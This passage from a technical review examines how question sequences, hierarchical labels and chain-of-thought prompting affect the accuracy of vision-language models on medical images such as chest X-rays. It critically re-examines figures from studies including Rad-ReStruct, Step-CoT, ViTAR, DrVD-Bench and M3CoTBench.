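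If such a check removed four in five false alarms and one in ten real findings, the false-alarm rate per question would fall from 5% to 1%, and the chance of at least one false alarm on a normal X-ray would fall from 51% to 13%. Sensitivity would fall from 80% to 72%. The benefit would be smaller if the model based the second answer on the same misread shadow as the first. The model could also invent a sign of a pneumothorax that isn't there.

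Another option is to ask the broad question first and use the checklist only if the answer is yes. At most 5% of healthy patients would then get a false alarm. But the model would skip the checklist for the 40 patients whose abnormalities it missed on the first question.

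## Methods that train models on sequences of questions

Another way to make a model check particular features is to train it on ordered questions with known answers. Unlike questioning without retraining, this can change what the model extracts from the image. Radiology reports record conclusions but few of the observations behind them, so this training might teach the model what the reports leave out. Most papers on such methods report higher accuracy, but often much smaller gains in sensitivity. Few experiments test whether the order of the questions matters.

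### Turning a report into questions

If a report describes a small right pneumothorax that hasn't pushed the heart to one side, the usual training label would be "pneumothorax", the same as for a fully collapsed lung. A series of questions can also preserve the pneumothorax's side and size and the heart's position.

It also changes how training penalises mistakes. With only a final label, the penalty is −ln P(diagnosis | image), which doesn't distinguish a model that overlooked the air from one that detected it and gave it the wrong name. With a sequence, the penalty is a sum over the steps:

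penalty = −ln P(answer 1 | image) − ln P(answer 2 | image, answer 1) − …

A model might give the correct answer a probability of 0.9 when asked whether anything is abnormal, but only 0.1 when asked where. The two penalties are then 0.11 and 2.30, so training mostly corrects the location.

Question sequences made from radiology reports can only draw on what the radiologist wrote, so they contain more about describing abnormalities than about ruling them out.

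### A tree of questions

In *Rad-ReStruct*, Pellegrini, Keicher and colleagues (2023) built an early dataset of this kind from 3,720 chest X-rays and 3,597 reports. Medical experts had already coded the findings in a fixed vocabulary, with entries such as "infiltrate/lung/upper lobe/left/patchy/mild". The researchers arranged these codes into a tree. The top level has 25 questions about whether a general kind of finding exists, followed by 216 about specific findings, such as pneumonia, and 477 about attributes, such as location and severity.

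The hi-VQA model receives the image, the current question and the relevant earlier questions and answers. It picks from a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. During training it receives the correct earlier answers, but during testing it receives its own, so training gives it no practice in recovering from its mistakes. If it answers no to a general question, the software marks everything below that question as negative.

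The table shows the effect of the earlier answers. Report accuracy is the share of reports with every answer correct. Precision and recall (also called sensitivity) are averages over all possible answers in the tree, so rare answers count as much as common ones.

| Model | Report accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image only, no questions | 31.3% | 65.6% | 31.2% |
| Questions without earlier answers | 26.2% | 59.9% | 34.1% |
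| Questions with earlier answers | 32.6% | 70.7% | 32.1% |

Adding the earlier answers made the model's positive answers more reliable but slightly lowered recall. This helps if the main concern is fabricated findings, but not if it is missed findings. A simple classifier that received no questions got nearly as many reports completely right as the full model.

Report accuracy is also a poor measure of how well a model identifies detailed findings. A model can complete a healthy patient's report correctly by answering "no" to every top-level question. hi-VQA's recall was 4.4% on attribute questions and 63.5% on top-level questions. The top-level average includes the "no" answers, so a model that always answered "no" would score about 50%.

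Pellegrini and colleagues also tried the method on VQA-RAD. They grouped its questions into five levels, from scan type to details such as size and colour. Including earlier questions and answers raised accuracy from 74.5% to 76.3%, or about eight more correct answers out of 451.

A text-generating model can use the same tree of questions. *RaDialog* (2023) describes a radiology chat model that answered the Rad-ReStruct questions as a conversation. In the paper's comparison with hi-VQA, the chat model had higher recall (41.6% against 33.3%) but slightly lower precision (61.8% against 64.6%).

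### A separate prompt for each level

In *Hierarchical Modeling for Medical Visual Question Answering with Cross-Attention Fusion*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave each of the three levels its own answer layers and prompt, whereas hi-VQA uses one set of answer layers for all three. The first prompt is "Focus on the global image", the second directs the model to different organs, and the third directs it to the difference in density between a lesion and the tissue around it. They also replaced the part of the network that combines image and text with one based on cross-attention, in which each part of the image draws on the most relevant words.

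The main results table mixes figures from two versions of hi-VQA. The new model's report accuracy was 39.9%, compared with 32.6% for the hi-VQA version that uses earlier answers. Its recall was only slightly higher (34.2% vs. 32.1%), and its precision was lower (69.8% vs. 70.7%).

Most of the gain in report accuracy came from cross-attention, the new way of combining image and text. Adding it alone raised report accuracy to 38.0%, and the level-specific parts added the remaining 1.9 points. When Zhang and colleagues added only the separate answer layers to hi-VQA, report accuracy rose by 1.1 points and recall fell by 1.4 points.

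The paper puts more weight on F1, which it reports as rising from 31.7% to 49.1%, but the 49.1% is probably wrong because F1 can't exceed about 45.9% with the reported precision and recall. For questions about objects, such as medical devices, the reported F1 of 84.6% is higher than both the precision (77.5%) and the recall (67.9%), although F1 always lies between the two.

Neither model prevents an early mistake from causing later ones. If a model answers correctly 80% of the time at each of three levels, and each answer depends on the one before, it gets all three levels right for only 51% of findings (0.8³). Zhang and colleagues give an example in which hi-VQA wrongly answers no to the first question and so gets the rest of the branch wrong. They list the same limitation for their own method.

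### Seven steps to a diagnosis

*Step-CoT* (Fan, Ou and colleagues, 2026) replaced the large tree with the same seven questions for every image. Its dataset has 10,068 chest X-rays from three public collections.

| Step | What the question asks | Answer options |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Is there abnormal density in the lungs? | None, increased, decreased, mixed |
| Distribution | How is it spread? | Focal, scattered, diffuse |
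| Pattern | What does it mainly look like? | Consolidation, ground-glass, reticular, cavity, nodule |
| Location | Where is it? | Right upper lobe, left upper lobe, lower lobes, both lungs, pleura or chest wall, mediastinum |
| Shape | What are its edges and interior like? | Well-circumscribed, spiculated, cavitary, scarring |
| Secondary effects | Does it affect nearby structures? | None, mediastinal shift, volume loss, effusion, pneumothorax, hyperinflation |
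| Diagnosis | What is the most likely diagnosis? | Normal or one of eight conditions |

Clinical experts designed the questions. A language model, DeepSeek-R1, then answered them from each patient's written report and gave a reason for each answer. The researchers told the model to use earlier answers when choosing later ones and to write "No Answer" when the report didn't contain the information and the model couldn't infer it. One board-certified physician reviewed the labels.

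The answers therefore describe the report, and DeepSeek could write them without using the X-ray. In a worked example in the appendix to *Step-CoT*, DeepSeek's reason for the first answer begins, "The report explicitly states no focal consolidation". A model trained to write such reasons could cite a report that was not in its input.

On a normal X-ray, the first answer is "No abnormality", the next five are "N/A" and the last is "Normal". Of the 7,043 training images, 4,750 are normal, so only the other 2,293 can supply details about a lesion. The questions also fit some conditions poorly. The first is only about the lungs, so for a patient with an enlarged heart and clear lungs, the correct answers could be "No abnormality" at step one and "Cardiomegaly" at step seven.

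### The teacher and student models

Fan and colleagues trained two models on these labels. Both choose from fixed options, unlike medical vision-language models that write their answers. The larger model, the teacher, encodes the image and the text of all seven questions. A network connects the questions to a shared memory, where the model stores its prediction after each answer for use in later steps.

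The student is smaller and gets only the image. It has seven simple classifiers, one per step, with a small update to its image features between steps. At each step, training minimises

student loss = L_label + 0.5 × L_teacher + L_similarity

Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher model. L_label is the usual penalty for a wrong answer. L_teacher measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, so the student can learn, for example, that the teacher gave pneumonia the second-highest probability, close to that of its top answer. L_similarity trains the student to represent images similarly to the teacher.

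The student's diagnostic accuracy was 77.5%, close to the teacher's 78.3%, and it took 1.5 milliseconds per image instead of 22.8. A model trained with the help of the questions can therefore do almost as well without them when it answers. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from the labels and the teacher's probabilities during training, rather than from asking the model the questions in sequence when it is used.

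### Training with and without the steps

Fan and colleagues also trained six existing image-and-text models with and without the intermediate steps. This comes close to the missing test of whether training on observations helps, because the images stayed the same. But the models were classifiers, so the results may not apply to models that write answers.

Accuracy at the diagnosis step rose for all six models, by 3.8 to 9.3 percentage points. But 1,019 of the 1,518 test images are normal, so a program that always answered "Normal" would be right 67.1% of the time. Without the steps, four of the six models did worse than that. The next table includes this program for comparison, with its sensitivity and specificity averaged over the nine diagnoses, which seems to be the paper's method too.

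| Model, diagnosis step | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "Normal" | 67.1% | 11.1% | 88.9% |
| BiomedCLIP without steps | 69.3% | 19.4% | 91.8% |
| BiomedCLIP with steps | 73.1% | 21.7% | 93.5% |
| Student | 77.5% | 41.8% | 96.0% |
| Teacher | 78.3% | 46.0% | 96.6% |

BiomedCLIP's sensitivity rose the most of the six, but only by 2.3 points. The others gained between 1.6 and 2.2. These gains could easily be due to chance, because only seven test images show a pneumothorax. If all nine diagnoses count equally, getting one more of those seven right raises average sensitivity by 1.6 points.

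BiomedCLIP's AUC rose much more, from 55.6% to 76.0%. Training on the steps may have helped the model distinguish the conditions without making it name a disease much more often. If so, a lower threshold might let it detect more cases, along with more false alarms.

The teacher also makes many errors despite its 78.3% accuracy. Its sensitivity averaged 46.0% over nine diagnoses, which were normal and eight diseases. If it correctly recognised at least 95% of the normal images, its average sensitivity for the eight diseases would be about 40%.

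In its detection step, accuracy was 91.8%, sensitivity 63.1% and specificity 94.6%. The low sensitivity probably reflects poor results on the less common of the four options, such as decreased density, the category a pneumothorax would usually fall into. Few images have those answers, so poor results on them barely lower accuracy. The sensitivity doesn't mean that the teacher missed 37% of abnormal X-rays. About a third of the test images are abnormal, so if the question were a plain yes or no, the reported sensitivity and specificity would give an accuracy of about 84%, not 91.8%.

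Fan and colleagues report that the teacher outperformed clinicians on 200 cases, with 79.8% accuracy at the diagnosis step against 73.1%. The clinicians did much better than the teacher on secondary effects, at 91.0% against 75.2%. DeepSeek produced the reference answers from the reports. Unlike the clinicians, the teacher had trained on thousands of answers produced the same way, so the comparison partly measures familiarity with the labels.

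A test on another dataset gives better evidence that the steps help. Without further training, the six models classified 985 X-rays from ChestX-ray8, each showing one of eight conditions. Those trained with steps were 5.2 to 7.3 points more accurate than those trained without them, and their sensitivity was 2.9 to 4.7 points higher. Because none of these images is normal, the models couldn't have gained by answering "Normal" more often, but the test also can't show whether the step-trained models raised more false alarms on healthy patients.

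### Marking a region and looking again

In all these methods, the model's view of the image stays the same throughout the sequence. Some newer methods have the model return to the image before answering, partly because long written reasoning can make a model rely less on the image. *Think More or Look Again?* (2026) discusses this problem.

Chen, Rui and colleagues (2025), in *Think Twice to See More*, trained a model called ViTAR to answer in two rounds. In the first, it writes a short thought and gives the coordinates of one or more boxes around the relevant regions. Software draws the boxes on the image and returns the marked image to the model. In the second, the model reconsiders the marked regions and answers. In one example, an ordinary model describes narrowed segments of the spine as continuous, while ViTAR marks three separate segments, notes that the segments between them look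 normal, and chooses the correct pattern.

The researchers started from Lingshu, a medical model with 7 billion parameters. They first trained it on 1,000 examples of the two-round process, with thoughts that GPT-4o had written from known lesion locations. They then used reinforcement learning on 16,601 questions generated from 19 object-detection datasets. The model received a reward of 0.2 for a correctly formatted first round, 0.2 for a correctly formatted answer and 1 for choosing the right answer.

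The reward doesn't depend on where the boxes are. A model that marks healthy tissue and guesses correctly gets the full 1.4, while one that marks the lesion and misnames it gets 0.4. *MedEyes* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues) warns that this kind of training can reinforce reasoning that sounds coherent but is clinically wrong. Leaving out a reward for location does avoid the cost of having experts mark lesions, which *MedVR* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also aims to do.

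| Test | Lingshu | ViTAR |
|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD | 62.2% | 70.1% |
| SLAKE | 78.9% | 80.8% |
| PMC-VQA | 55.6% | 57.2% |
| OmniMedVQA | 71.7% | 74.2% |
| PathVQA | 71.7% | 67.0% |
| Average of seven tests | 62.1% | 64.0% |

Chen and colleagues attribute the drop on PathVQA to the training data, because Lingshu had trained on that dataset and their own data contained few pathology images. That is plausible, but training data could also explain the gains. ViTAR had extra training on thousands of questions about lesions and their locations, which could have helped even without the second look.

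The researchers also gave ViTAR human annotations of the relevant organs and lesions on SLAKE, but accuracy rose only from 80.8% to 82.0%. Either ViTAR's own boxes were already good enough for most of these questions, or the answers didn't depend much on them. Attention maps show that the model focused more on annotated lesions in the second round, but not that this changed its answers. Testing ViTAR with randomly placed boxes would help settle this.

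### Questions to a simulated patient

Asking a patient can reveal facts that questions about the image can't, because the image doesn't contain them. In *PatientVLM Meets DocVLM* (Lokesh, Penamakuri and colleagues, 2026), one model, DocVLM, plays a doctor and another, PatientVLM, plays a patient. DocVLM receives an image, a list of possible diagnoses and the conversation so far, and asks one question at a time, such as whether a skin lesion itches or how often it appears. PatientVLM answers in at most 15 words. After eight questions, the researchers use the image, the conversation and the correct diagnosis to train DocVLM.

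Four models were tested on chest X-rays, pathology images, retinal photographs and photographs of skin lesions. Training with conversations raised F1 by an average of 11.5 points compared with training on images alone. MedGemma's F1 on retinal photographs, for example, rose from 71.2% to 81.3%.

However, the simulated patient is given the correct diagnosis and is instructed to answer in a way that fits it without naming it. Clinicians who reviewed 210 conversations found none in which the patient revealed the diagnosis outright, and they rated 96.9% of the exchanges as clinically relevant. But the patient can still give the diagnosis away by describing its typical signs.

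Results from models without extra training suggest that this happened. Qwen2.5-VL identified pneumonia on chest X-rays with 39.4% accuracy from the image alone and 94.6% with the conversation added. The image was the same, so nearly all the improvement must have come from the patient's answers. Real patients don't know whether they have pneumonia, and their symptoms overlap with those of other illnesses.

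The pathology results are harder to explain as better history-taking, because the categories in that dataset are types of tissue seen under a microscope, which a patient can't feel or describe. Training with conversations still raised F1 by 4.2 to 14.6 points. Lokesh and colleagues didn't test a simulated patient without access to the diagnosis, so it's unclear how much of the gain depends on that access.

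F1 also depended on the number of questions. With Gemma 3 as the doctor, F1 on skin lesions rose from 63.5% after two questions to 81.9% after eight, compared with 78.3% for the version trained on images alone. On all four datasets, conversations with eight questions gave a higher F1 than image-only training, but those with two, four or six gave a lower one, even though the patient knew the answer.

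### Order, detail or more training

Training on a sequence of questions can help for at least three reasons. Earlier answers may help with later questions, the extra labels may describe the image in more detail, or the model may get more training. Most of the comparisons change more than one of these at once.

| Comparison | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| hi-VQA with and without earlier answers | Access to earlier answers | Report accuracy +6.4 points, recall −2.0 |
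| Zhang and colleagues, with and without level-specific parts | Prompts and answer layers for each level | Report accuracy +1.9 points |
| Six models with and without Step-CoT's steps | Detail, number of labels and any effect of order | Accuracy +3.8 to +9.3 points |
| ViTAR and Lingshu | Training data, reinforcement learning and the second look | Average accuracy +1.9 points |
| DocVLM with and without conversations | Information from the patient and, for one model, length of training | Average F1 +11.5 points |

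Pellegrini and colleagues' experiment best isolates the effect of earlier answers, because both versions trained on the same images, questions and labels. But it doesn't show that general to specific is the best order. Earlier answers also make clear what a question refers to. "What is the degree?" is ambiguous without the previous question about pneumonia, so a fairer baseline would use "What is the degree of the pneumonia?"

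In a second test of this, removing the Step-CoT teacher's memory lowered accuracy at the diagnosis step from 78.3% to 65.5%. Fan and colleagues take this as evidence that information from earlier steps is essential. But accuracy fell even more at the detection step, from 91.8% to 73.7%, although that step has no earlier answers to remember. Removing the memory must therefore have harmed the network in some other way, which could also explain much of the drop at the diagnosis step.

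Removing the text of the questions lowered the teacher's diagnostic accuracy to 72.1%, but the student scored higher without using any text. This is further evidence that detailed labels help, though the student also learned from the teacher's probabilities.

Some of the labels may help because they nearly give away the diagnosis. "Pneumothorax" and "effusion" are options for both secondary effects and diagnosis, and "nodule" is both a pattern and a diagnosis, so training on these steps partly repeats the final label. Removing the overlapping options would show whether the model benefits from learning about density, shape and location.

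Unequal amounts of training are a particular problem in the DocVLM comparison. The researchers trained InternVL3 for one pass through the data with images alone, but describe ten passes for training with conversations. InternVL3 also had the largest gain, 37.2 points of F1 on skin lesions. The other three models had ten passes in both conditions and gained between 3.6 and 24.5 points on that test.

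A better experiment would train one text-generating model in four ways, using the same images and the same number of steps. The first version would train on only the diagnosis, the second on all seven answers as separate questions, the third on the seven questions in clinical order with earlier answers included, and the fourth on the same questions and earlier answers in random order. Comparing the first two would show how much the detailed labels help, and comparing the last two would show how much the clinical order helps. None of these studies includes that comparison, although the ClinHallu benchmark does include a fine-tuning experiment.

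## Experiments comparing direct and step-by-step answers

Several studies keep the model fixed and change only the prompt, so differences in training can't explain their results. In most of them, models answered questions about medical images less accurately when they wrote out their reasoning or answered over several turns. The main result showing higher accuracy comes from a study of text questions.

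### Independent, multi-turn and joint questioning

In DrVD-Bench, Zhou and colleagues compared all three formats on 487 images (CT, MRI and ultrasound scans, X-rays and pathology slides). The five models they tested had to reply with only option letters, so the experiment compares ways of asking and doesn't measure the effect of written reasoning. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Lesion, independent | Lesion, multi-turn | Lesion, joint | Diagnosis, independent | Diagnosis, multi-turn | Diagnosis, joint |
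|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45 | 45 | 54 | 40 | 40 | 41 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 38 | 36 | 51 | 33 | 30 | 38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51 | 38 | 61 | 48 | 35 | 55 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 44 | 47 | 47 | 36 | 37 | 38 |
| Grok-3 | 38 | 20 | 46 | 33 | 18 | 35 |
| Average | 43.2 | 37.2 | 51.8 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 41.4 |

Joint questioning gave the best diagnosis score for every model. Multi-turn questioning, the closest of the three to progressive questioning, did worst on average. Nearly all of the loss came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose diagnosis score fell by 13 points, and Grok-3, whose score fell by 15. The other three models' scores changed by three points or less.

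Zhou and colleagues conclude that models lose track of the conversation and carry early errors into later answers, but their figures only partly fit that explanation. No answers precede the first question, about the type of scan, yet Gemini's accuracy on it fell from 100% to 92% and Qwen's from 99% to 85% in the multi-turn format. Grok-3 identified the scan type 99% of the time in both formats, so it had few errors to carry forward, but its accuracy on the next question, about the body part, fell from 87% to 59%. Something else about the multi-turn format must have hurt these models. The instructions at the start of the prompt differed between formats, and the researchers marked a reply wrong if software couldn't extract an option from it, so refusals or badly formatted replies may have contributed to the drops.

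### Hints in the later questions

Joint questioning may have done best partly because the later questions contain hints about the earlier answers. For example, if the organ options are liver, kidney, spleen and pancreas, and most of the diagnoses listed in a later question are kidney diseases, a model could choose "kidney" without using the image.

Zhou and colleagues anticipated this and gave the lesion and diagnosis questions eight options each in the joint prompt, compared with four in the independent one, which made guessing harder. If Gemini guessed at random whenever it couldn't identify the diagnosis, its 48% score with four options means that it identified about 31% of the diagnoses, and its 55% with eight options means that it identified about 49%. By this estimate, the raw scores understate the advantage of joint questioning.

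Longer lists don't remove the hints, however, because the correct lesion still has to fit the correct diagnosis. Results on the organ question provide some evidence that hints mattered. Average accuracy rose from 57.2% with independent questioning to 68.2% with joint questioning, a much larger gain than for diagnosis. Better earlier answers can't explain this gain, because only the scan-type question comes before the organ question in the joint prompt, and the models got the scan type right at least 99% of the time in both formats. The later questions could explain it, but so could a change in wording, since the joint prompt includes the phrase "appears to be abnormal" in the organ question, which implies that one of the organs is.

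Researchers could separate these explanations by asking each question independently but including the option lists from later questions. A patient who uploads a scan has no list containing the correct diagnosis, so any gain from the lists would disappear in ordinary use.

### Correct diagnoses and missed lesions

DrVD-Bench also tests whether models notice the lesions that should support a diagnosis. Zhou and colleagues digitally removed a lesion from a scan, showed the model the original and edited versions side by side, and asked which type of lesion was missing. On CT scans, OpenAI's o3 answered correctly 19% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 16%, both below the 26% expected from random guessing. Yet on CT questions about diagnosis, they scored 52% and 71%. Zhou and colleagues call this "overdiagnosis without understanding" and attribute it to training on reports that give the diagnosis without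 the observations behind it.

The pattern is weaker outside CT. Gemini identified 48% of the erased lesions on X-rays and 59% on ultrasound. On X-rays, it was much better at recognising lesions (57%) than at diagnosis (25%), the reverse of its CT results. Across all 19 models and image types, diagnosis scores averaged about 47% and lesion scores about 45%. In the three-format experiment, where models answered both questions about the same images, every model did better on the lesion than on the diagnosis.

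The erasure test is also unusual because a model has to compare two pictures and work out what is missing. It may do this badly even if it uses lesions properly in a single scan. Gurram and colleagues test whether a model still reports a lesion after it is removed, which gives more direct evidence that diagnoses don't always depend on the lesion.

### Chain of thought on five medical tests

Wu and colleagues compared direct answering with chain of thought for seven models on VQA-RAD, SLAKE, PMC-VQA, PathVQA and OmniMedVQA. The table gives average accuracy over the five tests.

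| Model | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.43% | 59.10% | −3.33 |
| InternVL3-8B | 63.17% | 58.19% | −4.98 |
| Lingshu-7B (medical) | 70.41% | 61.87% | −8.54 |
| Hulu-Med-7B (medical) | 76.42% | 62.09% | −14.33 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 72.13% | 67.04% | −5.09 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.47% | 46.22% | −4.25 |
| Grok-4-fast | 58.41% | 57.02% | −1.39 |

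Chain of thought lowered accuracy in 34 of the 35 combinations of model and test. The exception was InternVL3 on PathVQA, where accuracy rose by 0.08 percentage points. Accuracy fell most for the medical models, with Hulu-Med dropping from 87.37% to 63.24% on SLAKE.

Answer format may explain part of the drop. The direct prompt asked for a single word or phrase, which resembles the reference answers in these datasets. The chain-of-thought prompt asked for a final answer in a box and set no limit on its length, so a grader might reject a correct answer because it contained extra words. This could matter most for medical models that had learned to give short answers to such questions. But format can't explain the whole drop, because all seven models also did worse with chain of thought on OmniMedVQA, which is multiple-choice. Chain of thought also raised Qwen3-VL's accuracy on five tests of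 general images and science questions.

Wu and colleagues think the problem is perception, because the model relies more on its own description of the image as the reasoning chain gets longer. If it describes a faint line at the edge of the lung as a rib, it treats the line as a rib in every later step. A direct answer avoids this error because it has no written description to build on.

This conflicts with an earlier experiment, in which Yan and colleagues found that describing the image first raised average accuracy on ProbMed's paired questions. Direct answers that rely on learned patterns rather than the image do badly on those pairs. Wu and colleagues used tests that are easier to answer from the wording alone, which may favour direct answering.

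### Blurred, black and missing images

To test their explanation, Wu and colleagues showed two models, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3, increasingly blurred images from OmniMedVQA. Accuracy with chain of thought fell sharply as the blur increased, while accuracy with direct answers fell more slowly and stayed fairly high even under severe blur. Removing the image or replacing it with a black one also reduced accuracy more with chain of thought than with direct answers.

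Wu and colleagues call direct answers' resistance to missing images "pseudo-robustness" because it may come from the language prior, so it doesn't mean that direct answers are more reliable. Chain of thought seems to make the model depend more on the image, which would be an advantage if the model could interpret it well.

Another possible explanation is that a model asked to reason is more likely to detect that the image is black. If it reports this and declines to answer, it gets no credit, while a model that guesses "yes" is often right. Declining would be much safer in a clinic. Accuracy alone can't distinguish a model that declines from one that reasons to a wrong answer.

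### Supplying the region and a description

If poor perception causes the drop, better information about the image should help chain of thought more than direct answering. Wu and colleagues tested this on SLAKE by putting the coordinates of a box around the relevant region in the prompt and adding a description of the image written by a stronger model. The table shows accuracy with neither aid and with both.

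| Model | Direct, no aid | Chain of thought, no aid | Direct, both aids | Chain of thought, both aids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 71.91% | 66.16% | 84.35% | 84.45% |
| InternVL3-8B | 73.99% | 68.71% | 85.11% | 85.29% |
| Lingshu-7B | 82.00% | 75.77% | 85.57% | 85.77% |
| Hulu-Med-7B | 87.37% | 63.24% | 88.50% | 77.85% |

Chain of thought improved by 10 to 18 points and caught up with direct answering in three of the four models. It led by only 0.1 to 0.2 points, effectively a tie, though Wu and colleagues describe this as a reversal. Once the models had good information about the image, reasoning no longer lowered the scores of those three, but it didn't noticeably raise them.

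The descriptions may also have given away some answers. If the question is whether the heart is enlarged and the description mentions an enlarged heart, the model only has to read the text. Direct answers improved too, by about 8 to 10 points for the two general-purpose models when they received the description without the boxes. When Wu and colleagues supplied wrong boxes and descriptions, chain-of-thought accuracy fell sharply. They take this as evidence that the reasoning depends on accurate perception, but a model that copied from the text would show the same drop. Giving the models the descriptions without the images would have shown how many questions they could answer from the text alone.

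The boxes are better evidence because they don't name an abnormality. Used alone, they raised Lingshu's accuracy by 6.98 points with chain of thought and by 2.07 points with direct answering. For InternVL3, the gains were 6.97 and 4.30 points. But a box can still reveal the answer to a question about location, and many users wouldn't know where to draw it.

Wu and colleagues suggest taking such cues from documents that usually accompany a scan. A referral note of sudden chest pain on the right side could direct the model to that lung without revealing the finding. Cues from a finished radiology report would be less useful for testing perception, because the report contains the conclusion.

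### Eighteen models on a wider range of images

*M3CoTBench* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on 1,079 images from 24 types of examination, including eye photographs, endoscopy and blood smears. Each image has one question, and the tasks range from naming the type of scan to choosing a treatment. The researchers told each model either to give only the final answer or to write out all its intermediate steps. Fifteen of the 18 models were less accurate when they wrote out the steps, and average accuracy across all 18 fell by about 2 points. The table shows results for eight models.

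| Model | Direct | Step by step | Change in points | Time relative to a direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lingshu-7B | 50.00% | 42.08% | −7.92 | 8.4 times |
| InternVL3.5-30B | 63.81% | 57.65% | −6.16 | 16.7 times |
| Qwen3-VL-Instruct-8B | 51.30% | 46.62% | −4.68 | 93.9 times |
| GPT-5 | 58.76% | 58.29% | −0.47 | 1.1 times |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 51.34% | 51.07% | −0.27 | 2.7 times |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.24% | 60.10% | −0.14 | 1.5 times |
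| GPT-4.1 | 56.77% | 58.11% | +1.34 | 5.1 times |
| Qwen3-VL-Thinking-8B | 48.33% | 52.83% | +4.50 | 2.8 times |

One question is worth 0.09 points, so the losses for GPT-5, Claude and Gemini are one to five questions each and are best read as no change. GPT-5 often skipped the steps even when told to write them, so its comparison is a weak test of chain of thought.

The gains for the two Qwen3-VL-Thinking models also need careful interpretation. Their developer trained them to reason before answering, and instructing them to answer directly seems to have lowered their performance. On direct answers, the 8-billion-parameter version scored lower than its ordinary counterpart (48.33% against 51.30%). When each model was scored in its better mode, the reasoning version led by only 1.5 points, and the larger pair differed by 0.8 points. This agrees with the Shanghai laboratory's comparison of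 newer models, in which reasoning made little difference to image reading.

Jiang and colleagues also examined how the written steps went wrong. In one case, a model treated a narrow angle at the front of the eye and deposits on the iris as the main evidence, wrongly concluded that the patient had angle-closure glaucoma, and recommended the wrong treatment. In another, a model described the shape of a blood cell's nucleus but ignored the granules, which should have decided the answer. Later steps justified the mistake instead of correcting it. These selected examples show how step-by-step reasoning can fail, but not how often each kind of failure occurs. The ClinHallu benchmark addresses that question more directly.

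### The study in which chain of thought helped

Kim and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025). They tested 11 models and found that chain of thought significantly reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of comparisons, after correcting for multiple statistical tests. With chain of thought, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 87.6% to more than 97%.

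The seven tasks behind these results come from Med-HALT, a text benchmark, and none of them used images. In three, the model has to judge a suggested answer to a medical question, recognise that none of the listed options is correct, or spot a nonsensical question. In the other four, it has to match research papers to their titles, identification numbers or web links. In a separate part of the study, physicians graded replies about published case records. One prompt in that part mentions images, but it didn't compare chain of thought with direct answers. *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (2026), a review that applies some of the same results to imaging, acknowledges that Med-HALT is weighted towards language tasks.

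The difference in task explains much of the conflict. In a text question, the model receives all the facts in words, and writing out the steps can help it combine them or notice a contradiction. When Kim and colleagues had physicians examine the remaining errors, 64% to 72% came from faulty reasoning about causes or timing, not from missing knowledge. In an image question, the model first has to extract the facts from the picture, and if it overlooks a faint line, more reasoning can't supply it.

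Chain of thought doesn't always help with text questions, however. In *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested MedGemma on 4,183 text questions from Indian medical entrance exams. Chain of thought turned 750 correct answers into wrong ones and 512 wrong answers into correct ones, lowering accuracy by 5.7 percentage points. Two models appear in both a text study and M3CoTBench, which allows a comparison of the effects of task and model.

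| Model | Questions | Direct | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Text (Med-HALT) | 87.6% | over 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Images (M3CoTBench) | 60.2% | 60.1% |
| MedGemma 4B | Text (medical entrance exams) | 47.6% | 41.9% |
| MedGemma 4B | Images (M3CoTBench) | 43.3% | 41.3% |

Answering step by step helped Gemini with text and made no difference with images. The much smaller MedGemma did worse on both when it answered in steps. A model has to reason well to benefit from step-by-step answering, and a small medical model may not reason well enough. In one example from Sadanandan and Behzadan, MedGemma correctly identified a case of pesticide poisoning and its antidote, then continued reasoning and chose a drug that would have made the patient worse.

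Technical limits probably account for some of MedGemma's loss on text. Sadanandan and Behzadan cut off replies after 256 tokens and marked any reply without a readable answer as wrong, which would penalise long reasoning chains cut off before the answer. Small format changes also had large effects, with shuffled answer options changing MedGemma's choice 59.1% of the time. Any comparison in which the prompts differ in more than the reasoning therefore calls for caution, including the one between four and eight options in DrVD-Bench.

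The difference in measures matters less than the word "hallucination" suggests. In the scoring that Kim and colleagues describe for Med-HALT, a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 0.25, so

average score = accuracy − 0.25 × (1 − accuracy) = 1.25 × accuracy − 0.25

The score therefore tracks accuracy, and any wrong answer counts as a hallucination. It might be an incorrect web link for a research paper, which has little in common with an invented pneumothorax. The image studies also report accuracy, so a fall from 72% to 67% could mean more fabricated findings, more missed findings or more errors about which organ the scan shows.

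Kim and colleagues also discuss CoMT, a method for writing reports on images. CoMT turns each existing report into six questions, from the type of scan to the patient's overall condition, and restates the earlier answers in each new question. By their account, it reduced the most serious hallucinations by 38% compared with ordinary report generation. This is evidence for ordered questions about images, but CoMT uses the questions as training data, so the result doesn't show how the same questions would affect a model without that training.

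Kim and colleagues also surveyed health professionals and researchers, and report that 91.8% of respondents had encountered medical hallucinations and 84.7% thought they could harm patients. The survey had 70 complete responses, and 91.8% of 70 isn't a whole number, so the percentage presumably covers only those who answered that question. In the paper's detailed account, only 37 people had encountered hallucinations. Kim and colleagues call the respondents clinicians, but only 23 of the 75 participants were physicians, and more than that were medical researchers. Participants mentioned hallucinations in literature reviews 38 times and in diagnosing patients 15 times. Most said they checked answers against other sources. The survey covered AI tools in general, so it can't show how often people encounter errors about images.

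### How errors build up over five steps

Suppose a model answers the five questions about the X-ray with a small pneumothorax, from the type of image to the diagnosis. Each answer depends on the one before, and each has a 90% chance of being correct if all the earlier ones are. The chance that all five are correct is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.9⁵ ≈ 59%

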